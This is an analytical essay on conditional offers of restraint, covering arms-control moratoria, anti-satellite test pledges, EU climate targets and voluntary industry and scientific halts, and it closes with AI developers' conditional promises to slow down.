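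On 4 August 2025 the Russian Foreign Ministry announced that Russia no longer felt bound by its moratorium, citing American deployments in Europe and Asia. Russia could reasonably cite the American Typhon launcher as grounds for ending the moratorium under the terms of its offer. However, it had developed and used the Oreshnik missile before the announcement, which freed it to station a missile it already had. NATO's refusal to match the offer did not restrain Russia, but there is no good reason to think that accepting it would have.

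### New START without inspectors

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 800 launchers, including those not in use. The treaty became partly informal in practice before it expired. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. In early 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation and demanded that the United States end its support for Ukraine, but Russia said it would stay within the numerical limits. Russia stopped providing data and notifications, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

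The United States responded by withholding its own data and notifications and revoking the visas of Russian inspectors, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025). It said it would reverse these steps if Russia returned to compliance, and it kept to the limits on weapons. This was milder than strict tit-for-tat, but Russia had not yet openly broken those limits.

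Satellites can count missile silos and submarines reasonably well, but they cannot detect how many warheads a missile carries. A country with 100 missiles, each carrying two warheads but with room for four, could double its deployed warheads from 200 to 400 without building or moving a launcher. Inspectors under New START could go to a base and look at the warheads on a chosen missile, as Defence Blog's *Russia violates nuclear pact terms* explains, but they could no longer do so after 2023.

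This made it impossible to say whether Russia stayed under 1,550 warheads. In January 2025 the U.S. Department of State reported that it could not give Russian totals. American reports had found no large-scale breach, but the one for 2024 said that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it. The Arms Control Association's *Arms Control and Proliferation Profile* gives an estimate for mid-2025 of about 870 warheads on Russia's land-based missiles and 640 on its submarines, a total of 1,510. Since the treaty counted each deployed bomber as one warhead, Russia could have had only 40 deployed bombers before it went over the limit, and the estimate could easily have been wrong by more than 40 warheads.

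### The offer of a further year

On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's central limits for one year after it expired, if the United States did the same. He did not offer to bring back inspections. Two weeks later Trump told reporters that the offer sounded like a good idea, but his government did not formally accept it. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

The United States objected mainly because it wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), a Russian newspaper report on the first six months without limits. In 2013 the Pentagon thought it could safely go below New START's limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Growing Push to Halt and Reverse the New Nuclear Arms Race*, but China's arsenal has grown a great deal since then. An escape clause like the one in the 1930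 London naval treaty might have helped by letting the United States exceed the limits in response to Chinese building without accusing Russia of anything. But the offer was only for a year, too short for China to change the balance much, so the United States could have accepted it at little risk while still seeking a wider agreement.

For a few weeks after New START ended, it seemed that the United States and Russia might still hold back. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) described a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two governments talked. Later in February, a State Department official said he was not aware of any informal understanding on the limits, according to Antiwar.com's *State Department Official*. Russia said it would still observe the limits if the United States did. This repeated an offer that the United States had declined,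 and both governments could later say they had promised nothing.

By late 2026, neither government had announced that it had exceeded the old limits. In July Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the United Nations in Geneva, told RIA Novosti that the United States was not yet talking about a direct increase in warheads, but had confirmed it was ready to load stored warheads onto missiles and convert some aircraft back to carrying nuclear weapons. Gatilov blamed the United States for the treaty's end, so his account of its plans is not neutral, though he had no obvious reason to understate them.

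Talks had not begun either. In August a source told Kommersant that there was no dialogue and that Russia saw no point in making further proposals. On 28 September the Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that talks should have begun "yesterday" and would take a long time, according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026). In November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. They also repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war, a statement that doesn't commit any of them to a numerical limit.

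### Why some promises survived bad relations

The American cuts of 1991 have lasted longest. Russian reciprocity does little to explain this, since the United States completed its cuts while doubting that Russia was doing the same. The US Army had little use for the weapons, because short-range missiles in western Germany could reach only a newly united Germany and countries that had just left the Soviet bloc. The destroyed warheads would also have taken years to replace, whereas Russia put many of its weapons in storage and could reverse its cuts more easily.

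New START's limits are a harder case, because both countries still valued the weapons. Each may have stayed near 1,550 warheads from 2023 to 2026 because it expected the other to exceed the limit if it did. That would fit Schelling's description of restraint, in which each side holds back for fear that the other will resume its buildup. But both were also replacing old missiles, and loading extra warheads across a whole force takes time. Without records from inside the two governments, it is hard to tell whether they chose to hold back or were delayed in building up.

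Legal obligation does not seem to have decided whether limits lasted. Russia developed the 9M729 while a treaty banned it, and stopped New START's data exchanges while that treaty was still in force. Inspection mattered more, though more for some weapons than for others. The United States could tolerate uncertainty about a few dozen Russian warheads because its submarines would survive an attack and could retaliate regardless. NATO was much less willing to overlook a few dozen mobile missiles within range of its capitals when it had no comparable missiles of its own.

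## Anti-satellite tests and climate targets: offers the main rival did not match

Nuclear tests and missile limits were mostly a matter between two governments, but debris in orbit can hit any country's spacecraft, and one country's emissions warm the whole planet. An offer of restraint on anti-satellite tests or emissions might therefore achieve something even if the main rival refuses it, provided enough other countries join. But one holdout can still do a lot of harm. China destroyed a satellite with a missile in January 2007, and more than 2,500 pieces were still in orbit 18 years later, according to *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*, a briefing from the Secure World Foundation, an American organisation that studies space security.

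### Andropov's pledge of 1983

On 18 August 1983 Yuri Andropov told visiting American senators that the Soviet Union would not be the first to put anti-satellite weapons into space. The promise would hold as long as other countries, "including the United States", refrained from stationing such weapons there, according to the official wording that Issraelyan (1983) sent to the Committee on Disarmament in Geneva in *Letter dated 25 August 1983 addressed to the Chairman*.

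The Soviet Union already had a working weapon, a satellite that could hunt down other satellites. The United States had retired its last anti-satellite missiles in 1975 and was about to test a new one, launched from an F-15 fighter. Like Brezhnev's missile freeze the year before, the pledge would have preserved a Soviet lead. In *Dangerous Stalemate*, the senators (Pell, Long and colleagues, 1983) reported that the moratorium posed few difficulties for Moscow, which probably saw little need for more tests soon, and that it served to turn public opinion against the American tests. They still urged the Reagan administration to negotiate, because Andropov had also proposed a treaty under which both sides would dismantle their existing systems. He said "Of course!" after being asked three times whether he would accept the necessary verification.

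The pledge was also loosely worded. A missile fired from an aircraft is never stationed in space, so the United States could have argued that its tests did not trigger the condition. In June 1984 Andropov's successor, Konstantin Chernenko, said the moratorium would stand unless the United States carried out new tests, according to the newspaper report *U.S. cool on move to ban space weapons*. The White House accused Moscow of seeking a monopoly. Reagan then offered to consider a moratorium once arms talks resumed. When they resumed in early 1985, Soviet negotiators instead asked for a ban on all "space attack weapons". The United States rejected that proposal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Star Wars' Foes in Congress Try to Block Testing*.

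On 13 September 1985 an F-15 pilot shot down an ageing American research satellite. Moscow was now free to test under Chernenko's terms, but it did not. In December Congress barred further American tests against objects in space as long as the Soviet Union held off. Peace Magazine called this the first significant mutual constraint on the superpowers' arms race since SALT II, the 1979 treaty on long-range weapons. Congress had matched the Soviet halt after the president refused to, as it would again over nuclear tests in 1992.

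To get around the ban, the Air Force planned to point the missile's heat sensor at stars, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Plan to Continue ASAT Testing Reported*. But the Pentagon cancelled the missile in 1988. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Flying Tomato Can* attributes the cancellation to cost overruns and technical faults as well as the politics of arms control. That May the House voted 205 to 197 against making the test ban permanent, by which time the administration had stopped asking for money to test. Congress had made the ban conditional on Soviet restraint, which kept it in force for about three years, though a cheaper and more reliable missile might have outlasted it.

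### The American pledge of 2022

In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile fired from the ground. The debris eventually came to more than 1,800 trackable pieces, and the seven people aboard the International Space Station, two of them Russian, took shelter in their capsules. On 18 April 2022 the United States pledged "not to conduct destructive, direct-ascent" missile tests against satellites, and said it wanted this to become an international norm (Kimball, 2022, *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban*). (A direct-ascent weapon flies straight up from the Earth to its target.) The pledge was not strictly a conditional offer, because it named no rival and set no terms, though any later president could drop it.

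The United States gave up very little. It had destroyed a satellite in 2008 with a converted missile-defence interceptor, but the Carnegie Endowment (2022) pointed out that since the Cold War it had not declared any intention to field a dedicated weapon of this kind. The wording leaves the United States free to develop such a weapon, test it without hitting anything, and even use it in a war. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* argues that destructive tests have little military value, since a satellite follows a predictable path and is easier to hit than a missile. A country that can intercept missiles has therefore already tested most of what it needs to hit a satellite.

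A government planning to fight in space could have made the same promise and lost almost nothing. Under the costly-signal model, then, Russia and China had no reason to change their view of American intentions.

On 7 December 2022 the General Assembly called on all states to make the same commitment, by 155 votes to 9 with 9 abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and India abstained, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *U.N. Approves Resolution Not to Conduct Destructive ASAT Tests*. Far fewer governments have made the pledge themselves. Secure World Foundation's *Multilateral Space Security Initiatives* (2023, since updated) counted 38 by November 2024, including the United States. The total was already 37 in October 2023, so growth had nearly stopped after the first eighteen months. The Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome* (October 2026) still put the number at about three dozen.

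Only four countries have destroyed a satellite in this way, and of those only the United States has joined the pledge. Most of the other countries that joined lacked the ability to carry out such a test.

### What Russia and China want instead

Moscow and Beijing say they want a binding treaty against placing weapons in space, and they cite Golden Dome, President Trump's plan for a missile defence that includes interceptors in orbit. Russia made its own voluntary pledge in 2004 not to be the first to put weapons in space. By October 2025, 37 countries had made the same pledge, almost exactly as many as had made the American one. The Secure World Foundation finds evidence that Russia may have tested weapons in orbit in 2017, 2019 and 2021, which weakens its case.

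Each side has thus gathered a few dozen supporters for a rule that mainly restricts the other. Washington wants to ban the missile tests that Russia and China have run, while Moscow and Beijing want to ban the orbital interceptors that Washington wants to build. The Lowy Institute article concludes that each offers a binding rule only where it gives up little it values. The American pledge did have one clear success with other countries in the General Assembly, where it gave the United States an alternative to the Russian and Chinese draft treaty after 2022. According to the Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral*, the United States had often been on the defensive in votes on space because it opposed the draft without offering an alternative.

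### Whether a cheap pledge can still build a norm

No government appears to have blown up a satellite with a missile since the American pledge, which might suggest that the norm is working. But such tests were always rare. Russia and China carried out two between them in the fifteen years from 2007 to 2021. At that rate, the chance of seeing none from them in the four and a half years after April 2022 would be

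e^(−4.5 × 2/15) ≈ 0.55,

so the quiet was more likely than not even if nobody had pledged anything.

A norm can still work without revealing anyone's intentions, by making an act more embarrassing. Destructive anti-satellite tests suit such a norm because a cloud of debris is easy to recognise and the country responsible is obvious within hours. For most other proposed space rules, it is hard to define what is banned, because a satellite that can repair another can also disable it. The pledge has also brought a modest gain even though the rivals refused it, because it may deter a fifth country from testing more than it restrains the four that already have. Japan, Germany and France could probably build an anti-satellite missile, and all three have joined.

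The United States has done little to strengthen the norm it started. Congress has never written the pledge into law. In July 2026 an American delegate gave a UN working group seven proposals for responsible behaviour in space, and the pledge was not among them. The Federation of American Scientists also faults Washington for citing Chinese and Russian tests but not American or Indian ones when it made the pledge, which made the pledge easier to dismiss as partisan.

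Competition has moved to weapons the pledge does not cover, much as navies turned to cruisers after 1922. On 14 September 2026 the American Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, said for the first time that the United States had weapons in orbit, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons* (2026). Two days later a Russian deputy foreign minister said there was still time for a treaty to prevent an arms race. In October China fired a projectile from a satellite at a missile launched from Earth, the first test of its kind, though it is unclear whether the projectile hit.

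*New Details On China's Orbital Missile Interceptor Test* (Altman, 2026) reports Meink's explanation that the United States and its allies had long restricted their own space weapons in the hope that others would too. Rivals kept testing, he said, and eventually it became "irresponsible" not to respond. If he is right, rivals did not match years of American restraint. But Meink was also trying to secure money for Golden Dome, and China and Russia could reply that they had nothing to match because they could neither see nor check that restraint.

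### The European Union's 30 per cent

The European Union made a more explicit offer on emissions. In March 2007 its leaders set a target of cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 20 per cent from 1990 levels by 2020, whatever other countries did. The cut would rise to 30 per cent if other developed countries committed themselves to "comparable emission reductions" and the more advanced developing countries contributed "adequately according to their responsibilities and respective capabilities".

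The EU's offer was still open when governments met in Copenhagen in December 2009, but it was not central to the talks. On the last night, President Barack Obama settled the main terms of the Copenhagen Accord with the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa, with no European leader in the room. The political scientists Karin Bäckstrand and Ole Elgström later described the EU as sidelined, and its aims as too far from what the other large emitters would accept.

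Underdal, Hovi and colleagues (2012), in *Can conditional commitments break the climate change negotiations deadlock?*, divided the question of leverage into two parts: how far a cut by one big emitter changes what cuts cost the others, and what domestic politics will allow. Neither looks promising for the EU's offer. The extra ten points came to about 560 million tonnes a year, slightly more than 1 per cent of the world's emissions, which is a small inducement for a country deciding whether to rebuild its power stations. In Washington the obstacle was the Senate, which never voted on the climate bill that the House had narrowly passed in June 2009. An additional European cut gave a senator from a coal state little reason to change sides.

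It was also unclear what counted as a comparable effort. The United States offered to cut its emissions by about 17 per cent from 2005 levels, if Congress agreed. How this offer compared with the European targets depended on the base year used to measure the cuts.

| Target for 2020 | Cut from 1990 | Cut from 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| EU, unconditional | 20% | about 14% |
| EU, conditional | 30% | about 25% |
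| United States | about 4% | 17% |

The American offer was a fifth of the emissions cut the EU had promised to make alone if both were measured from 1990, but larger if they were measured from 2005. The EU preferred the 1990 baseline, and in May 2010 the European Commission, its executive, judged that the conditions had not been met.

By then the recession had made the targets cheaper to meet. Factories had closed or cut output, and by 2009 European emissions were already about 14 per cent below their 1990 level. The Commission had estimated in 2008 that the 20 per cent target would cost €70 billion a year by 2020. It now estimated €48 billion for that target and €81 billion for a 30 per cent cut. The larger cut would therefore cost €11 billion a year more than the EU had first agreed to pay for the smaller one.

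This made the offer easier to keep but less useful in bargaining. In July 2010 the British, French and German ministers responsible for climate policy called for the EU to adopt the 30 per cent target regardless of what others did, in its own economic interest. Rivals then had even less reason to make concessions for a cut the EU might make anyway. Poland, which relied heavily on coal, resisted, and the target stayed at 20 per cent. By 2020, emissions in the 27 countries that remained after Britain left the EU were about 31 per cent below 1990 levels, partly because of the pandemic.

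### What a vague condition does

Suppose that matching costs a rival 2, and that the further European cut is worth 3 to it. If the condition is clear, the rival gains 1 by meeting it. If the condition is vague, the rival must guess the chance, r, that the EU will declare itself satisfied, and matching pays only if

3r > 2, that is, if r > 2/3.

If the rival has an even chance of being judged to have met the condition, it expects to lose half a point by matching the offer, so it doesn't match. It would have matched if the condition were clear, even though what it gives up and what it stands to gain are the same. The rival also has to pass laws and close plants before it learns whether it has met the condition.

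The same vagueness also protected the EU. It could see what others offered, and what its own economy could bear, before deciding whether they had done enough, and nobody could prove it had broken its word. Vagueness also helped 27 governments to agree, since Poland and Britain could sign the same sentence and expect different things from it. If the condition had instead been a cut of, say, 10 per cent from 1990 by every developed country, rivals would have known exactly what would bring the larger European cut, and the EU would have had to deliver it even in a bad year. A numerical condition could also have been set so high that the Americans were bound to refuse, which would have made it a joker.

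Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023), in *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, tested how the public responds to such pledges in three experiments across ten major emitting countries. Only unconditional pledges increased support for ambitious policy in other countries. Conditional pledges were better suited to winning support at home, where voters want to know that other countries will pay too. The experiments tested members of the public rather than negotiators, but governments need public consent to make expensive cuts. If the result applies to 2009, the EU's unconditional promise of a 20 per cent cut probably did more to persuade people abroad than its conditional offer of 30 per cent.

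## Firms and scientists: what keeps members in a voluntary halt

The European Union could pass laws to keep its own promise on emissions. Companies and scientists who agree to stop something have no such power over one another, and a member who starts again usually breaks no law. Even so, some of their halts have lasted for decades.

| Halt | What its members were waiting for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
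| Some recombinant DNA experiments, 1974–75 | Evidence about the hazards, or ways to contain them | Rules replaced it |
| Making H5N1 flu more transmissible, 2012–13 | 60 days of discussion | Members kept it up for a year, then lifted it as countries settled their rules |
| Spirits advertising on American radio (from 1936) and television (from 1948) | Nothing specific | Seagram broke it in 1996 |
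| Advertising Japanese cars with over 276 horsepower, from 1989 | Nothing specific | Carmakers evaded it, and Honda broke it in 2004 |
| Facial recognition for American police, from 2020 | A national law (Microsoft), one year (Amazon), nothing (IBM) | No national law; Amazon and Microsoft kept their halts, and IBM took a British contract |

None of these members promised to hold back only while a named rival did. In practice, though, each distiller and carmaker depended on its competitors to hold back too, much as rival states do.

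### Gene splicing and Asilomar

By 1973 biologists could join DNA from different organisms and copy the result, called recombinant DNA, in bacteria. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, an open letter in *Science*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked researchers throughout the world to join them in putting off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and linking DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. *E. coli*, the usual laboratory bacterium, also lives in the human gut and can swap genes with bacteria that cause disease. They advised only caution about putting other animal DNA into bacteria.

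The eleven signatories admitted that the risks were only potential. They proposed to wait until someone had evaluated the hazards or found ways to contain them, so the halt depended on evidence rather than on what competitors did. Colleagues also had reason to expect a short wait, because the signatories called for an international meeting early the next year and asked the director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to set up a committee to write guidelines.

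The halt dismayed many scientists but was "universally observed", according to Paul Berg's *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (2004). Berg, a Stanford biochemist, had led the committee, so he had some interest in saying so. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* supports his account, though without inspectors a small breach could have gone unnoticed.

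In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, with lawyers, officials and journalists present. The scientists concluded that the work should go ahead under strict guidelines, though some prominent participants objected. The NIH issued its guidelines in 1976, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia, and agencies in other countries did the same. The original halt had lasted about seven months. Berg writes that in the thirty years that followed, scientists carried out hundreds of millions of such experiments without any documented harm to public health.

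Two of the signatories, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, had done some of the experiments that made the technique possible. People with much to gain from continuing were thus among the first to stop, which made it harder for others to call the halt a trick to hold them back. But commercial interest was already growing. Stanford filed for a patent on the technique in November 1974, during the halt, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Berg doubted that a meeting like Asilomar could settle newer disputes in biology, partly because so many now involve economic self-interest.

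### Sixty days that became a year

The flu researchers who stopped in 2012 were under more pressure. Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had made H5N1 bird flu spread more easily among ferrets. An American advisory board feared that others could copy the work to do harm and recommended against publishing it in full (NIH, 2012). The board asked both the scientists and the editors of *Science* and *Nature*, which had already accepted the papers, to remove parts of them.

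On 20 January 2012 the researchers announced a 60-day pause (Los Angeles Times, *Controversial bird flu research to resume*). When they ended it, they wrote that its purpose had been to explain the benefits of the work and give governments time to review their policies (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2013, *Transmission studies resume for avian flu*). Fouchier also acknowledged at the start that they were worried that governments might step in to stop the research (CIDRAP, *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*).

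The pause lasted 369 days, about six times as long as planned. When 40 scientists lifted it on 23 January 2013, they supported new work only in countries that had dealt with the safety issues, according to CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013). China, Canada and countries in the European Union had decided to go ahead, but the United States was still weeks away from its guidelines. Fouchier saw no reason to wait for the Americans, and asked in Science News' *H5N1 influenza research moratorium ends* whether the United States would have waited if the Netherlands had been late.

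### Funders, journals and small numbers

Scientists gain from an experiment mainly by publishing it, so they would gain little by breaking a halt in secret. Editors can remove most of the reward by rejecting the paper, and funders can refuse the money needed to continue. In the flu case, one American institute had funded both studies. Its director, Anthony Fauci, described the coming guidelines as a matter of "what we will fund or not fund".

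Journal editors and funding agencies can pressure only scientists who need publications and civilian grants. Western editors and the NIH could not pressure the Soviet biologists working on secret weapons in the 1970s.

Small groups also give a halt fewer chances to fail. Suppose each member has a 2 per cent chance of breaking the halt in any year, whatever the others do. The chance that all n members keep it for a year is

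0.98^n.

With 11 members, the number who signed Berg's letter, the chance of getting through a year is 80 per cent. With 40, it is 45 per cent, and with 200 it is below 2 per cent. The chance also falls over time, and a group of 11 would have only about an 11 per cent chance of getting through ten years. By this reckoning, a halt among competing companies that lasted half a century must have been held together by something stronger than each member's good intentions.

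### The distillers' long absence from the air

American distillers stayed off the radio from 1936 and off television from 1948. Prohibition had recently ended, and they wanted to placate people who might try to ban spirits again. They offered to stay off the radio as an "olive branch", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Furor Brewing Over Seagram Plan for More TV Liquor Ads*. Beer and wine makers faced less opposition and saw no need to join.

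Drinkers could therefore switch to products that the halt did not cover. Between 1970 and 1995 spirits fell from 44 to 29 per cent of the American alcohol market, while beer rose from 45 to 59 per cent, according to Thomas Hemphill's 1998 article in Regulation, a magazine published by the libertarian Cato Institute. Industry analysts also pointed to healthier habits, drink-driving laws and a general move away from strong drinks, so advertising cannot explain the whole shift. But brewers spent $626 million in 1995 on television advertising, which the halt ruled out for distillers.

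In the autumn of 1995 executives at Seagram, one of the largest distillers, wrote a 27-page plan to abandon the halt. They decided to start advertising quietly on cable and local stations instead of announcing a change of policy. Seagram's first whisky commercial ran in March 1996 during a little-watched equestrian event on cable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Seagram Plans More TV Ads for Whiskey*. A Texas station showed another in June.

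Other distillers could easily see the breach but did not want to punish it. United Distillers said it had no plans to advertise but supported Seagram's right to do so, and the head of the trade association also defended that right. Tit-for-tat would not have punished Seagram, because the other distillers also wanted to advertise. On 7 November the association's policy board, which represented about 90 per cent of the spirits sold in the country, voted unanimously to end the halt.

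Fear of a law had helped to hold the halt together, but that fear restrains large firms more than small ones. Suppose television advertising would earn a distiller 4 but raise by 20 percentage points the chance of a law that would cost the industry 60. The industry's expected loss is 12. A firm with half the market bears 6 of this, so it stays off the air. A firm with a fifth of the market bears only 2.4, so it advertises and leaves its competitors to bear the rest.

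In May 1996 the Supreme Court struck down a Rhode Island ban on advertising liquor prices, which made it harder for any government to restrict truthful advertising. If such a ruling halved the added risk of a law in the example, even the firm with half the market would expect to lose only 3, and it too would advertise. Seagram had made its plan before the ruling, but Hemphill thought the ruling did much to prompt the association's vote. An editor at *Advertising Age* raised the possibility that Seagram could gain even from a public outcry, if the outcry led Washington to ban beer commercials as well.

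President Bill Clinton told the distillers to "get back on the ban", and a congressman promised a bill, but no law followed. In July 1997 the federal broadcasting regulator split two to two on whether to hold an inquiry. The television networks did more to keep spirits advertising off the air. ABC, CBS and Fox refused spirits commercials, which also protected them from a campaign against all alcohol advertising, including the beer commercials they depended on. NBC agreed to carry some in December 2001 but dropped the plan the next year, according to RCFP, a press-freedom organisation. Much of the restraint outlasted the distillers' support for it because the networks controlled access to viewers, as journals control access to readers.

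### A horsepower limit on paper

The Japanese carmakers' limit lasted fifteen years, partly because it restrained them so little. From 1989 they advertised no car made in Japan as having more than 276 horsepower. They wanted to avoid a power race in a country with a top speed limit of 62 miles per hour, according to a 2004 *Car and Driver* article quoted in The Autopian's *Electric Family Cars Are Becoming Too Powerful*. They also hoped to prevent government regulation, according to SlashGear's *The Unspoken Rule*.

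Engines were often more powerful than their makers stated. Nissan's Skyline GT-R made around 320 horsepower, according to The News Wheel's *Moments in Car History*. Garage Dreams' *Why Are Japanese Cars Limited To 276hp?* gives test results of 330 to 340 for a later version, about a fifth more than Nissan stated. These are enthusiasts' figures, and individual cars vary, but nobody seems to have been fooled. Car Throttle's *The Japanese Gentleman’s Agreement Explained* presents the agreement as something of a joke that everyone was in on.

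Any carmaker could have bought a competitor's car and measured its power, so the firms almost certainly knew. They probably put up with it because the limit still gave them less reason to spend money on bigger engines, since they could not advertise a higher figure than their rivals'. Carmakers who wanted to sell to enthusiasts could let the magazines reveal the true figure.

European and American manufacturers had never joined the agreement, and by the early 2000s their sports cars were openly more powerful. In July 2004 Itaru Koeda, who had chaired the Japanese carmakers' association, called for an end to the power limit, saying the association had found no link between speed and road deaths. That October Honda (2004) introduced a 300-horsepower saloon, the Legend, and other companies soon raised their horsepower figures.

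### Facial recognition and the police

In June 2020, as Americans protested against the police killing of George Floyd, three large technology companies announced halts on facial recognition within four days. IBM went first and set no condition, telling Congress in a letter that it no longer sold "general purpose" facial recognition software and opposed its use for mass surveillance or racial profiling (IBM, 2020). Amazon stopped police use of its Rekognition software for a year, to give Congress time to act. Microsoft promised not to sell the technology to American police until there was a national law "grounded in human rights" (Vanian, 2020, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police from using its facial-recognition*).

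The companies gave up little business. Microsoft said it was not selling facial recognition to American police departments, and *Black Lives Matter could change facial recognition forever* (2020), a column in The Nation Thailand, noted that none of the three was a major supplier to the police. Most departments bought from lesser-known firms, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Amazon to extend pause on police use of facial recognition*. If the companies in a halt make a tenth of the sales, and nine in ten of their customers switch to other suppliers, police use falls by only 1 per cent.

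On the day of the announcement, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned against letting "all of the responsible companies in the country cede this market" to firms with fewer scruples. A national law would have bound those firms too, so by making one its condition, Microsoft was indirectly asking for its competitors' restraint. It was also trying to influence the law. The American Civil Liberties Union accused Microsoft of promoting state bills that would legitimise and expand police use of the technology.

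Congress passed no such law. In May 2021 Amazon extended its halt "until further notice", as Courthouse News reported. In September 2026 lawmakers were still reintroducing a bill that would require explicit congressional authorisation for federal biometric systems (Kimery, 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*).

Meanwhile Amazon's halt had become narrower. In January 2024 it emerged that the FBI was using Rekognition in a project to find weapons, nudity and other items in images. Amazon replied that its halt had only ever covered police use of face comparison in criminal investigations. Its original announcement had said simply "police use", and archived copies of its terms first show the limit to criminal investigations on 26 June 2020, sixteen days after the announcement, according to Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale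 to FBI despite moratorium*. Rekognition has separate functions for objects and faces, and the FBI would not say which ones it could use, so there is no proof that Amazon broke even its original promise.

Amazon may not be able to check this itself. Leaked documents indicate that an Israeli military unit uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians for analysis with Rekognition in early 2024, according to Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition*. The halt did not apply to foreign armies, but Amazon's cloud division responded that it could not see what its customers were running. It might therefore be unable to tell if a police department ignored the terms.

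IBM returned to face matching in June 2023, when the British government awarded it a £54.7 million contract for a biometrics system. The notice on Contracts Finder (2023) lists the last stage as facial matching for law enforcement. The system compares a photograph with a whole database of images. According to Wilding, in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*, IBM had called this the type of facial recognition most likely to be used for mass surveillance and racial profiling in September 2020. The company denied any conflict, saying that the system was not general purpose and could not process video of crowds. Both claims may be true, but few readers of the 2020 letter would have expected the contract.

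Microsoft's halt was still in place in 2023. It banned use "by or for state or local police in the US", wording that does not mention federal agencies.

### What changes when the rivals are companies

Naval powers in 1921 knew which countries could build a battleship, but nobody can list all the companies that might be selling face-matching software in two years, and a customer can switch to one of them in weeks. Competition law also restricts what rival companies may agree, so they have less freedom than states to bargain over the terms of a halt.

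Companies, unlike states, are subject to a government. A law can bind new firms and firms that never joined the halt, and it can punish a firm that claims to keep the halt while changing its terms. But passing a law can take a long time, and until then each company that holds back has to decide how many customers it is willing to lose.

In 1974 chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. DuPont, an American chemical company and the largest maker of these gases, told Congress that it would stop making them if credible evidence showed that they endangered health. The promise did not mention competitors, and it left DuPont to decide when the evidence was good enough. Berg and his colleagues had also tied their halt to evidence, but they asked an international meeting and a public agency to judge it.

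DuPont took from 1974 to 1988 to decide to stop making CFCs. In early March 1988 it was still telling senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. Later that month a panel of scientists organised by NASA reported that ozone had declined over much of the northern hemisphere, and within days DuPont announced that it would phase the gases out. Governments had already agreed in the Montreal Protocol of September 1987 to halve production, so DuPont's competitors faced limits too. The new evidence probably determined the timing, but if DuPont had stopped alone in 1974, it would have lost its customers to other manufacturers.

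## AI developers' offers to slow down, 2018 to 2026

Like DuPont, frontier developers (the companies training the most capable AI models) have made promises that depend on evidence they themselves judge. Since 2018 they have also made several that depend on what their competitors do.

| Date and offerer | Restraint offered | Condition | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, OpenAI | Stop competing and help a rival | A safety-minded rival is close to success | None of the usual ones |
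| April 2025, OpenAI | Keep safeguards at a set level | No rival releases a risky system without comparable ones | Limit with an escape clause |
| February 2026, Anthropic | Delay dangerous models | Anthropic believes it has a significant lead | Limit with an escape clause |
| June 2026, Anthropic | Slow or pause training | Other leading developers verifiably do so | Promise to act if others act |
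| 12 September 2026, Anthropic | Slow the growth of capabilities | Companies agree, and later governments | Promise to act if others act |
| 30 November 2026, Anthropic | Start training its next model at least six weeks late | None concerning rivals | First move |
| 30 November 2026, OpenAI | Observe limits on capability | Other developers accept them too | Promise to act if others act |

### Early promises and the ways out of them

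OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most work at least as well as people. In its 2018 charter, it worried that the last stage of development would become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". It committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

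In most conditional offers, a party holds back if its rival does. OpenAI offered to hold back if a rival was about to win, which could have kept both from rushing recklessly at the end. But OpenAI would decide whether the rival was safe enough and close enough, and a company has little reason to decide that in a competitor's favor. In the same charter, OpenAI said it had to be at the cutting edge to have any influence over AGI, which gave it a continuing reason not to step aside.

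OpenAI published new principles in April 2026 that omitted this promise, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. The company now described itself as "a much larger force in the world" than before. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* describes a shift of emphasis towards prosperity and the role of states. The old charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so a rival could not be sure whether the promise still applied.

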